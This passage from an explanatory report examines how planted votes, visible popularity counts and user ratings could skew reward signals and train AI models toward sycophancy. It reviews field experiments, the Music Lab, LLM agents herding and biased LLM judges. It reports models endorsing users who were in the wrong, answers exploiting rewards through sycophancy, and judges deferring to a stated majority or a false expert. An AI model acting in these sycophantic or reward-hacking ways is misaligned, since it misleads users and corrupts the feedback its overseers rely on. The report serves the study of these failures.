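If this comes out negative, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. In the worked example λ is 0.2, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 40%. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. Training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary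 training would have produced. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The penalty does not reduce sycophancy already in the base model. The base model agreed with the false belief 40% of the time, and the model trained with the penalty does too. If a company had already trained a model without the penalty and used it as the new base, the penalty would hold agreement at 64%.

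The company also has to update the penalty as the data changes. If it set λ at 0.2 and copied votes later widened the gap to 0.3, agreement would rise to about 52%. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

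The hardest requirement is a reliable detector. It has to identify when the user holds a false belief, even if they only imply it, and then distinguish answers that endorse the belief from those that stay neutral. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses one agreeing answer in five and makes no other mistakes. Agreement then rises to about 47%. The share of agreeing answers that the detector misses grows from 20% to about 40%, because training now favours undetected agreement.

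Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training, but Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked an assistant for feedback on 300 poems, varying whether the user claimed to like or dislike each one. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the ordinary reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while choosing with the penalised reward made it follow that opinion less. The experiment measured the tone of feedback on poems, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

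Fein and colleagues ran into that difficulty when they tried to remove the part of a reward model's internal activity that tracks agreement with the user. The method worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Among answers with very high rewards, 74 exploited the reward through sycophancy and 32 were genuine. The two groups' reward scores overlapped heavily, but the reward model's internal activity separated them clearly. A detector may therefore be feasible for some kinds of sycophancy even when a simple linear correction fails.

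A penalty can also push training towards a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its sycophancy didn't change significantly. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect. They recommend optimising for the corrected reward, then measuring the resulting answers, including their accuracy, length, confidence and rate of agreement with the user.

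## Field experiments that planted a first vote

A comment may have a high score because it is good, or because its early votes attracted later ones. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary voting records, because good comments tend to do well at every stage. They have therefore added votes at random to items on real websites. Since chance decides which items get an extra vote, a later difference in score between items that got one and items that didn't is good evidence that the vote caused it.

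### A news site that listed comments by date

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind on an unnamed news discussion site. They followed 101,281 comments over five months, giving 4,049 an artificial up-vote as soon as each was posted, giving 1,942 an artificial down-vote, and leaving the rest alone.

The next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. If five in a hundred readers would normally have up-voted the comment, the planted vote raised that to between six and seven. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average. According to MIT News, these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

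The planted down-votes attracted further down-votes, but they attracted even more up-votes from readers who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, so a planted down-vote had no significant effect on the final rating. Sinan Aral, one of the experimenters, told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence than of positive influence.

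Positive herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Some of these differences may be due to small samples, since there were only about 4,000 up-voted comments across all the topics. The size of the effect also depended on whether a user's friend or enemy on the site had written the comment. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved, noted that friends tended to correct the negative votes. He also asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site.

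### Changed opinion or greater turnout

A planted vote could raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of it. Most readers don't vote at all, and an existing vote may draw their attention to the comment and prompt more of them to do so. On a site where most votes are up-votes, extra voters raise the score even if they judge exactly as earlier voters did. In symbols, if u is the share of votes that are up-votes:

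expected score = views × turnout × (2u − 1)

Suppose 1,000 people see a comment, 5% of them vote, and 80% of the votes are up-votes. The comment gets 40 up-votes and 10 down-votes, for a score of 30. If turnout rises to 6% and opinions stay the same, it gets 48 up-votes and 12 down-votes, for a score of 36. If turnout stays at 5% but the share of up-votes rises to 86%, it gets 43 up-votes and 7 down-votes, and the score is again 36. Researchers therefore can't tell from the final score alone whether turnout or opinions changed.

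Muchnik and colleagues could separate changed opinion from greater turnout because they observed the same users many times and knew when each one up-voted, down-voted or abstained. This also let them check whether a planted up-vote mainly draws in people who up-vote everything. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence of this. The planted votes brought out more voters, but not noticeably more of one type than another. Within groups of similar users, however, the proportion of up-votes changed. Taylor concludes that changed opinion was at least one significant part of the effect. In the published abstract, Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to a mixture of changed opinion, greater turnout and the site's general tendency to up-vote.

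Greater turnout may also partly explain why down-votes were corrected. If a down-vote draws attention to a comment on a site where four votes in five are positive, the extra voters will push its score back up without meaning to correct anything. A later experiment supports the idea that negative signals attract participation. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, varied the comments that about a million Facebook users saw beneath posts for a racial justice organisation. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15–43% compared with no comments, while supportive ones had little effect. A down-vote alone might have a smaller effect than these written comments, because it doesn't give people an argument to respond to.

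### Reddit, where votes also decide what people see

Between September 2013 and January 2014, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran two similar experiments on Reddit, a much larger site where users vote on posts and comments. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same for new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

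*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports that an up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11.02% on average and a down-vote lowered them by 5.15%. An up-vote had no significant effect on the average score of comments, but a down-vote reduced it by 37.4%.

| Experiment | Items | Main order of display | After an up-vote | After a down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
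| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | Recency | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | Score | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | Votes, among replies to the same item | No significant change in the average | −37.4% |

These averages depend heavily on a few very popular items. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands. In an earlier report on the posts alone, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), a planted up-vote left the median score unchanged at 2, and a down-vote lowered it to 1. The up-vote mattered mostly for posts that were already going to do well. It made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Up-voted comments did differ from untreated ones in statistical tests that compare ranks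 instead of averages, although the difference faded when the vote arrived an hour late. The up-vote may therefore have affected comments in a way that the average was too erratic to show.

Another weakness of the comment experiment is its unequal group sizes. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but the final data contain 35,704 up-voted comments, 31,830 down-voted ones and 28,952 untreated ones. Chance would almost never produce gaps this large. Either the program didn't assign treatments equally or comments dropped out of the data at different rates, and uneven losses could bias the comparison. The three groups of posts are almost the same size, so those results are more trustworthy.

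The main difference from the earlier experiment is that a vote on Reddit also affects how many people see a post, because posts with higher scores appear higher up the page. In the formula above, a planted vote can therefore change the number of views as well as turnout and opinion. If an up-vote brought a post 11% more views and everyone who saw it judged it independently, its expected score would still rise by 11%. Glenski and Weninger think that greater visibility caused most of the increase for posts. They call the result herding, but the part caused by visibility is cumulative advantage through exposure.

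### Why the experiments disagree about down-votes

Both experiments show that a single arbitrary vote can change an item's final score. An up-vote had some lasting benefit in both, but the results differ on whether later voters offset the effect of a down-vote.

Exposure is a plausible explanation, because readers can only correct an unfair down-vote if they see the comment. On the site that listed comments by date, a down-voted comment kept its place, so many readers could still see it and vote it back up. On Reddit, it moved below other comments. Reddit showed only 200 comments per post by default, so in a busy discussion one down-vote could hide a comment from most readers. If down-voted comments lost 37% of their views, their average score could fall by 37% without anyone copying the down-vote.

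Friendships, which seem to have motivated corrections on the other site, were also much rarer on Reddit. More than 99.9% of the Reddit comments that Glenski and Weninger examined were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before. Down-votes may also have meant different things on the two sites. Reddit discouraged down-voting a post unless it was spam, off-topic or otherwise improper, so readers may have taken a down-vote as a warning.

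Neither team tested these explanations directly. Both left their site's ranking rule unchanged, and the Reddit data contain final scores but not the number of people who saw each item. In their 2015 report, Glenski and colleagues said the reason for the disagreement was unclear. The contrast is smaller among the most popular posts, where a planted down-vote did not reduce the chance of reaching a high score.

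A newer experiment did record views on a site where votes affect ranking. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave one or two anonymous up-votes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and compared them with untreated questions, for a full sample of 22,856. After four weeks, the up-voted questions averaged about 12 more views than the untreated questions, which averaged 75, and were about nine percentage points more likely to have received an answer. But apart from the planted votes, their scores had risen no more than those of the untreated questions, so the votes apparently increased exposure without causing herding.

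This result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because people rarely vote on these questions. Untreated questions gained only 0.07 votes on average. The margin of error is wide enough that planted votes could have raised that average by almost a quarter, which is nearly as large as the effect Muchnik and colleagues found. The vote totals also look odd, because the up-voted questions ended only about 0.2 votes ahead even though each had received at least one planted vote. If the site cancelled many of those votes, readers had fewer to copy.

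### Early success planted elsewhere

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt, whose model of self-correction appeared earlier, and three colleagues published experiments in which they gave arbitrary early successes to people and projects on four websites. These were the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia, and the petition site Change.org (Healy 2014, *success breeds success up to a point*). Recipients later had more success than similar people and projects that had received nothing. But larger early successes did not lead to greater success later, according to Stony Brook University's *study shows success breeds success*. This counts against a runaway process, in which a bigger lead should bring a bigger advantage.

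When researchers added 12 signatures to each of 100 Change.org petitions, those petitions attracted 2.32 more on average, compared with 1.74 for 100 others, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a repeat of the test, in which researchers planted 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures on each of 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, so the experiment measured social influence with almost no change in exposure, which the Reddit experiments could not do.

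Among people who signed only one of the petitions, the average number of new signatures rose about 70%, from 0.47 with 5 planted signatures to 0.81 with 59. It took roughly 150 planted signatures to produce one more real one, an effect far too small for copying alone to keep a petition growing. When the researchers included people who signed several petitions (one person signed 321), the effect was no longer significant.

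Planted popularity may do even less when a bad choice could do more harm. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) added stars, which work much like likes, to 100 of 622 new software packages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They bought some of the stars and asked acquaintances for the others. This raised the median star count from zero to between 20 and 65, depending on the group, but they found no effect on downloads over the next three months. They also found none in a second experiment that raised packages' median download count from about 20 to 100. Developers can inspect a package before using it, have good reason to avoid broken or malicious code, and may know that stars are for sale. But Shen and Sood warn that their experiments could have missed small effects and that a much larger number of stars might still work.

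The clearest case of correction in both directions comes from a paid film service. *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a telecommunications company changed where films appeared in a menu of popular titles and how many likes they showed. Over 24 weeks, 22,043 customers rented films from the menu. Moving a film up one place increased its weekly sales by 4% on average. But a promoted film received 33.1% fewer new likes than a film that belonged at that position would have, and a demoted film received 30.1% more. As a result, the films moved back towards their original ranks fairly quickly.

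Moving a film by one place had an 84% smaller effect for the quarter of films that customers were most likely to know already than for the rest. Godinho de Matos and colleagues tentatively suggest that outside information protected customers from herding. Someone who has heard a lot about a film has less reason to rely on other people's likes than someone judging a stranger's comment on the news.

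Approval can also change what its recipient does next. In the Stack Overflow experiment, people whose questions received a planted up-vote were 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks. But Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, found that giving Reddit users a small award did not make them more active afterwards or their later contributions more popular. A human author can ignore a stray vote, but if votes serve as reward for an assistant, training acts on them whether or not they were deserved.

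### What a planted vote implies for training

These experiments apply directly only where people can see earlier votes, as on Grok's public replies. They are only an analogy for private thumbs-up buttons, where neither the 32% increase nor the correction of down-votes can occur.

Where votes are visible, the way a company turns them into reward determines which distortions affect that reward. In the example with 1,000 readers, the planted vote raised up-votes from 40 to 48 if it increased turnout, or from 40 to 43 if it changed opinions. Both effects would distort a classifier like Meta's, which counts silence as a zero, but turnout would distort it more. A model trained only on whether votes were up or down would be affected by the change in opinions but not by the extra turnout.

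Inflated approval is the more worrying error in a reward signal, because training makes highly rated answers more common. Products that offer only a heart button collect no negative votes to offset it. Optimisation can also give the highest scores the most weight, and planted up-votes noticeably increased the chance of a very high score in both main experiments. But inflation favours sycophancy only if it raises ratings for agreeable answers more than for corrections.

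An invented example shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose users judging alone approve of agreeable answers 1.2 times as often as blunt ones, and the first visible vote is positive for 60% of agreeable answers and 50% of blunt ones. If a positive first vote raises later approval by 25% and a negative one has no effect, approval rises by an average of 15% for agreeable answers and 12.5% for blunt ones. Users then approve of agreeable answers about 1.23 times as often. Over ten rounds of the per-answer retraining described earlier, starting from an even mix, the share of agreeable answers would reach 89%, compared with 86% without visible votes, so users' own taste would account for nearly all of the shift.

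Down-votes could matter more on a site that ranks by score. If a negative first vote cut approval by 37.4%, as it did the scores of Reddit comments, and a positive one had no effect, the advantage would grow to about 1.26 and the share after ten rounds would be 91%. An honest correction that annoyed its first reader might then not be seen by readers who could have judged it more fairly.

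## Experimental markets: songs chosen by people and by language models

Researchers can measure the effect of one early vote by planting it on a comment. But a real site has only one history, so this method can't show how different the site's favourites would have been if other people had arrived first. To find out, researchers have built small artificial markets and run each one several times from the same starting point, first with people and later with language models.

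### The Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known of these markets, a website called the Music Lab. The researchers recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free. They could listen to as many songs as they liked, but the median participant listened to one and downloaded none.

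The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each and randomly assigned every participant to one of nine separate "worlds". In the independent world, with about 1,400 participants, the menu listed only the bands and their songs. In the other eight, with about 700 participants each, the menu also showed how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the menu was a grid in random order. In the second, it was a single column, and the eight worlds with counts put the most downloaded song at the top.

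The independent world shows what people choose when they can't see anyone else's choices. The other eight worlds had the same songs and similar participants, so if their charts differ more than chance would explain, the visible counts are the likely cause.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its share of all downloads in its world. They then compared the worlds on inequality and unpredictability. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient:

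G = average gap in share between two randomly chosen songs / (2 × average share)

This is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. They defined unpredictability as:

U = average gap between a song's shares in two different worlds

The average covers all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of worlds. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 5% in another, that pair contributes a difference of three percentage points. To see how much shares vary by chance alone, the researchers split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

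The averages in the table come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a later reanalysis of the data.

| Order of the menu | Inequality without counts | Inequality with counts | Unpredictability without counts | Unpredictability with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Most downloaded first | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

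Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict in both experiments. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 points is more than half of that. Still, the songs people liked best in the independent world rarely did badly in the others, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Ranking the songs on the menu clearly increased inequality. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that every world that showed counts in the second experiment was more unequal than the most unequal world in the first. The evidence that ranking also increased unpredictability is weaker, because the rise of about 50% between the experiments narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

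Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment, again using the ranked menu, with 2,930 people who were older and more international than the earlier participants. Inequality was about the same as before, but unpredictability seemed to be lower. These participants listened to about twice as many songs each, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this kept good songs from going unnoticed.

### An inverted chart

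In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts had earlier tested whether a false reputation could become a true one, using a similar market with 12,207 participants. After an initial period, they reversed the download rankings in two worlds. They swapped the download count and menu position of the most downloaded song with those of the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later participants saw these false counts, which then rose with each real download.

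For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Popularity in these worlds matched people's independent preferences less closely, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

The fall in downloads suggests that the inverted chart led people to listen to worse songs, which they then chose not to download. If they had simply downloaded whatever others seemed to like, inverting the chart would have changed which songs they downloaded but not necessarily how many.

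### What the counts changed

Krumme and colleagues built a model in which each download takes two steps. Someone first chooses a song to play:

chance of playing a song ∝ position × (α × appeal of its title + downloads so far)

People who play a song then download it at a rate that depends only on the song. Appeal is how often people played the song in the independent world, and position accounts for people clicking more on some parts of the screen than others. α determines how long the titles continue to matter as downloads accumulate.

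This is a version of Pólya's urn in which α sets how full the urn is at the start. The best-fitting α was 900 for the random grid and 200 for the ranked column, and each world ended with about 1,000 downloads. Early downloads therefore influenced later choices much more in the ranked experiment. The simulated markets came close to the real ones. In the ranked experiment, for example, the simulated inequality was 0.52 and the actual inequality was 0.51.

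Krumme and colleagues conclude that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This suggests that some songs were more successful because more people heard them. Suppose that 40% of listeners download each of two songs, but an early lead means that 200 people hear one and only 50 hear the other. The first gets 80 downloads and the second gets 20, although listeners like them equally. Dividing downloads by listens would give 40% for both.

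A good fit doesn't prove that the counts had no effect on judgement. Krumme and colleagues base part of their argument on finding that a title's appeal was unrelated to its song's download rate, but they measured this in the independent world, where nobody saw counts. Salganik and Watts's figures are consistent with a small effect. In the ranked experiment, people downloaded 40.1% of the songs they played when they could see counts and 37.7% when they couldn't. In the third experiment, the figures were 19.3% and 14.3%. The counts could have raised these rates by leading people to better songs or by making the same songs seem better.

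Either way, the effect on listening was much larger. Participants who saw the ranked menu had almost a 50% chance of playing the most popular song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle of the chart. With the unranked grid, the chances were about 20% for the most popular song and 7% for one in the middle.

In contrast, the news-site experiment by Muchnik and colleagues found signs that a visible vote changed readers' opinions of a comment. One possible reason is that a download gives people a song to keep, so they have little reason to take one they dislike, while a vote takes almost no effort and mainly expresses a view. A thumbs-up on an assistant's answer is more like the vote. The Music Lab is more like products that show people how popular each chat character is when they choose one.

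### Whether the better option catches up

The Music Lab worlds ended after about 700 participants, so their final charts may not have been stable. Van de Rijt reanalysed six experimental studies, including Music Lab, to see whether options he classed as inferior kept their early leads. Under his lock-in condition, a lead shrinks if new choices favour the leading option less strongly than past choices did. The table compares how strongly new and past choices favoured the leading option in some of the other studies.

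| Task | Earlier choices for the leading option | New choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of a line, after everyone else gave the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same task, after one other person gave the right answer | 88% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from, when most earlier guesses were wrong | 90% | 77% |
| Signing equally good petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Rating two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |

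The urn task is the most demanding test because it matches the information-cascade model and the experimenters paid participants for correct guesses. Participants gave the ball they drew more weight than they should have according to the theory, which made a wrong majority easier to overturn.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing both with the independent world. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 that a random sample of independent downloads would give. With the ranked menu, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, while a random sample would give 0.75. In the one world where the match worsened, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in every other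 world.

The rankings in the inverted worlds were also moving back toward what people preferred. The swap had promoted the less-liked song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the better-liked song gained ground. Among later participants in one world, the song ranked first before the swap got 99 downloads and the song ranked last got 58. In the other world, the counts were 75 and 74. Most songs could therefore still be ranked wrongly when the experiment stopped, as Salganik and Watts reported, even though the error was shrinking.

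None of these studies ran long enough to show a complete recovery, so van de Rijt ran a larger experiment. He asked 5,068 people recruited online to make seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two fictional election candidates. Between 31% and 41% of people judging alone chose the less popular option. He then gave that option a false lead, with about 93% of the total count, by starting its count between 100 and 138 and its rival's between 7 and 9. The first 100 people chose it about half the time, and later participants chose it less often. The other option eventually overtook it in all seven trials.

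The false lead was extreme as a percentage but fairly small as a number of votes. Almost 3,500 people saw the counts, so their real choices soon outnumbered the invented ones. A million false votes would take much longer to outnumber, although the petition study suggests that even a count of over a million has only a weak effect. In that study, it raised people's willingness to sign from 62% to 67%.

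In the restricted-exposure part of the experiment, people saw only the options picked by two randomly chosen earlier participants, and the inferior option stayed ahead in two of the seven trials.

Van de Rijt does not dispute that visible counts made success less predictable. A song's market share can depend heavily on luck even when the songs end up in roughly the right order. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ranked experiment from 2,500 listens to 100,000, simulated listeners found more songs they liked, and downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens. But unpredictability fell only from about 1.2 points to 0.8, while without counts it almost disappeared. If a company used raw popularity as a reward, the size of the reward could therefore depend a good deal on early luck, even if popularity ranked the options correctly.

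The songs in these markets never changed, but retraining an assistant uses popular answers as examples for new ones. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes a market closer to retraining, in which 1,008 people each chose a small black-and-white image, altered it and added the result to the collection. Some of them could see how often others had chosen each image, and this constrained innovation. Visible popularity might therefore narrow the range of new items as well as influence which existing ones succeed.

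### The same market with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models in place of people. They ran 12,960 agents on each model, or 168,480 in all. Each agent was a single run of a model told to answer as a person of a given age, gender, country and musical taste. The agents saw only the titles and lyrics of 48 songs, which were new so that the models couldn't have learned about their popularity in training.

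Each agent chose exactly four songs from a list of titles, read their lyrics, and decided which, if any, to recommend to others. Each recommendation added one to the song's count, which the next agent might see. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents without counts and 16 worlds of 720 agents each with counts. Eight of the 16 listed the titles in random order ("weak influence"), and the other eight listed the most recommended first ("strong influence").

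To measure how far the counts moved the agents' choices, Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence. In simplified form:

D = sum over songs of: share with counts × ln(share with counts / share without counts)

The divergence, D, is zero if the counts make no difference, and it grows faster than the shares move. Suppose two songs each get half the recommendations without counts. If counts change the split to 60–40, D is 0.02. If they change it to 80–20, a shift three times as large, D is 0.19, which is more than nine times as large.

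On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab's human participants under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Because of how the measure works, the difference in market shares is probably smaller. Models that don't reason step by step before answering diverged, on average, 2.4 times as much as those that do under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. GPT-5, a reasoning model, came close to the human level under strong influence. Gemma 3 4B, a small non-reasoning model from Google, diverged more than eight times as much as people.

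The first two columns of figures in this table show how closely market shares matched those in the independent world. The last two show how closely shares among the first 30 participants matched those among all later participants. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent choices, weak | Match with independent choices, strong | First 30 and later, weak | First 30 and later, strong |
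|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | over 0.99 |

Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 Gemma agents almost completely determined the final chart, which was only weakly related to what the same model preferred without counts. The early-choice figures for people and models are not strictly comparable, because 30 people in the Music Lab made only about 35 to 42 downloads in total, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The smaller human sample is noisier, which lowers its correlation with later choices.

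Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to diverge less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter was borderline statistically significant. The effects of general capability and step-by-step reasoning are hard to separate because there were only 13 models and the reasoning models mostly scored higher. Stronger models have appeared since, and Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to decline.

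The models' choices self-corrected less reliably than people's did. Hashemi and colleagues compared earlier and later choices, as van de Rijt had, and found that the match with independent preferences sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. This is more worrying for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5, whose choices already matched its independent preferences well and so needed less correction. Even the weaker models might recover over a longer run.

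### Comparing the models with people

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because the participants were not the only difference between the two experiments. People heard music and could stop after one song, while the agents read lyrics and each had to choose four songs. People also downloaded songs for themselves, whereas the agents decided what to recommend to others, so the agents had more reason to treat earlier recommendations as evidence. A fair comparison would need people to do the agents' version of the task.

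People's choices from the ranked menu also depended partly on a song's position, regardless of its popularity. Even when the order was random, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all positions. The ranked experiment may therefore understate how much more the models responded to the counts than people did.

Each population of agents also varied much less than a human crowd, because all the agents in it ran on the same model. The invented personas added some variety, but if the model tends to follow counts, every agent probably will too. A mix of models, or of models and people, might behave differently.

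Exposure seems to matter for the models too. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent choose 12 songs to read instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell by more than a third, from 1.19 to 0.75. But the agents could still see the counts while judging the lyrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining effect came from choosing songs and how much from judging them.

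### When models supply the ratings

Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, which gives other people's opinions a new way to influence the training data. Other users may not see a user's thumbs-up, but a company could still include it in the information it gives a judge. For example, a judge might raise its grade for an answer because it is told that 12 users liked that answer and eight liked another. If the company then adds this grade to a separate reward for user approval, it counts the same likes twice.

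*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests whether language-model judges follow a stated majority. It adds a line to the judge's prompt claiming that 90% of people prefer one of two answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls a preference for the majority's view, right or wrong, "bandwagon" bias. It cites an earlier set of tests that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons, but that figure covers six biases, including this one.

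*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing seven biases across nine sets of questions. The bandwagon cue had the largest negative effect on average, about twice that of an appeal to authority and more than twice that of a longer answer. These tests used stated majorities, whereas in Hashemi and colleagues' work the count came from the agents' own choices. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a series of judges who could see one another's verdicts would amplify an early mistake.

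Letting the judge check the facts may not be enough to prevent this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that examined the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert. It deferred to the expert and failed the work, scoring it 0.70, while the other judge scored it 0.99. This is one example, and it involves authority rather than a majority, but it shows that a judge can find the right evidence and still follow someone else's opinion.

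Following others is sometimes right, so training a judge to resist them can lead it to make new mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, which found that methods for making models resist mistaken peers generally also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and acceptance on questions whose answers a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on harder or more factual questions. On questions of taste, such as how gently to criticise a poem, there may be no correct answer to distinguish useful advice from herding.

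Hiding judges' verdicts from one another prevents copying, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury of judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, the same calculation gives only 82%. Judges that share a preference for agreeable answers could therefore approve them almost unanimously without herding.

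## Experiments on how users rate agreeable answers, and what training on such ratings does

People can also share a preference for agreeable answers without herding. To measure this preference, several research teams have asked people to rate assistants without seeing votes, counts or comments from anyone else.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they had, the models took their side 51% of the time on average.

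Three experiments then tested how 2,405 people in the United States reacted to such agreement. In two, participants imagined they had written one of these forum posts and read a reply that either took their side or, like the forum, told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an assistant that either agreed or disagreed with them. The table shows how much agreement changed their answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

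| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable assistant more and said they were more likely to use it again. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants whose assistant had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

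Training on these ratings would have rewarded the reply that left people less willing to apologise, even though no participant had copied another's rating. The reply's tone made no significant difference to its quality ratings, so participants seem to have rewarded the verdict more than the friendliness. In the imagined disputes, agreeing with the participant was sycophantic by the forum's standards. This is harder to establish for the real disputes, because the researchers heard only one side.

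The disagreeing assistant was rather extreme, which makes the size of the preference hard to interpret. The live-chat instructions, published in a preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), required one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The difference in ratings could therefore come from enjoying approval or from resenting condemnation. The experiments had no neutral version, and Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval.

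### A neutral assistant for comparison

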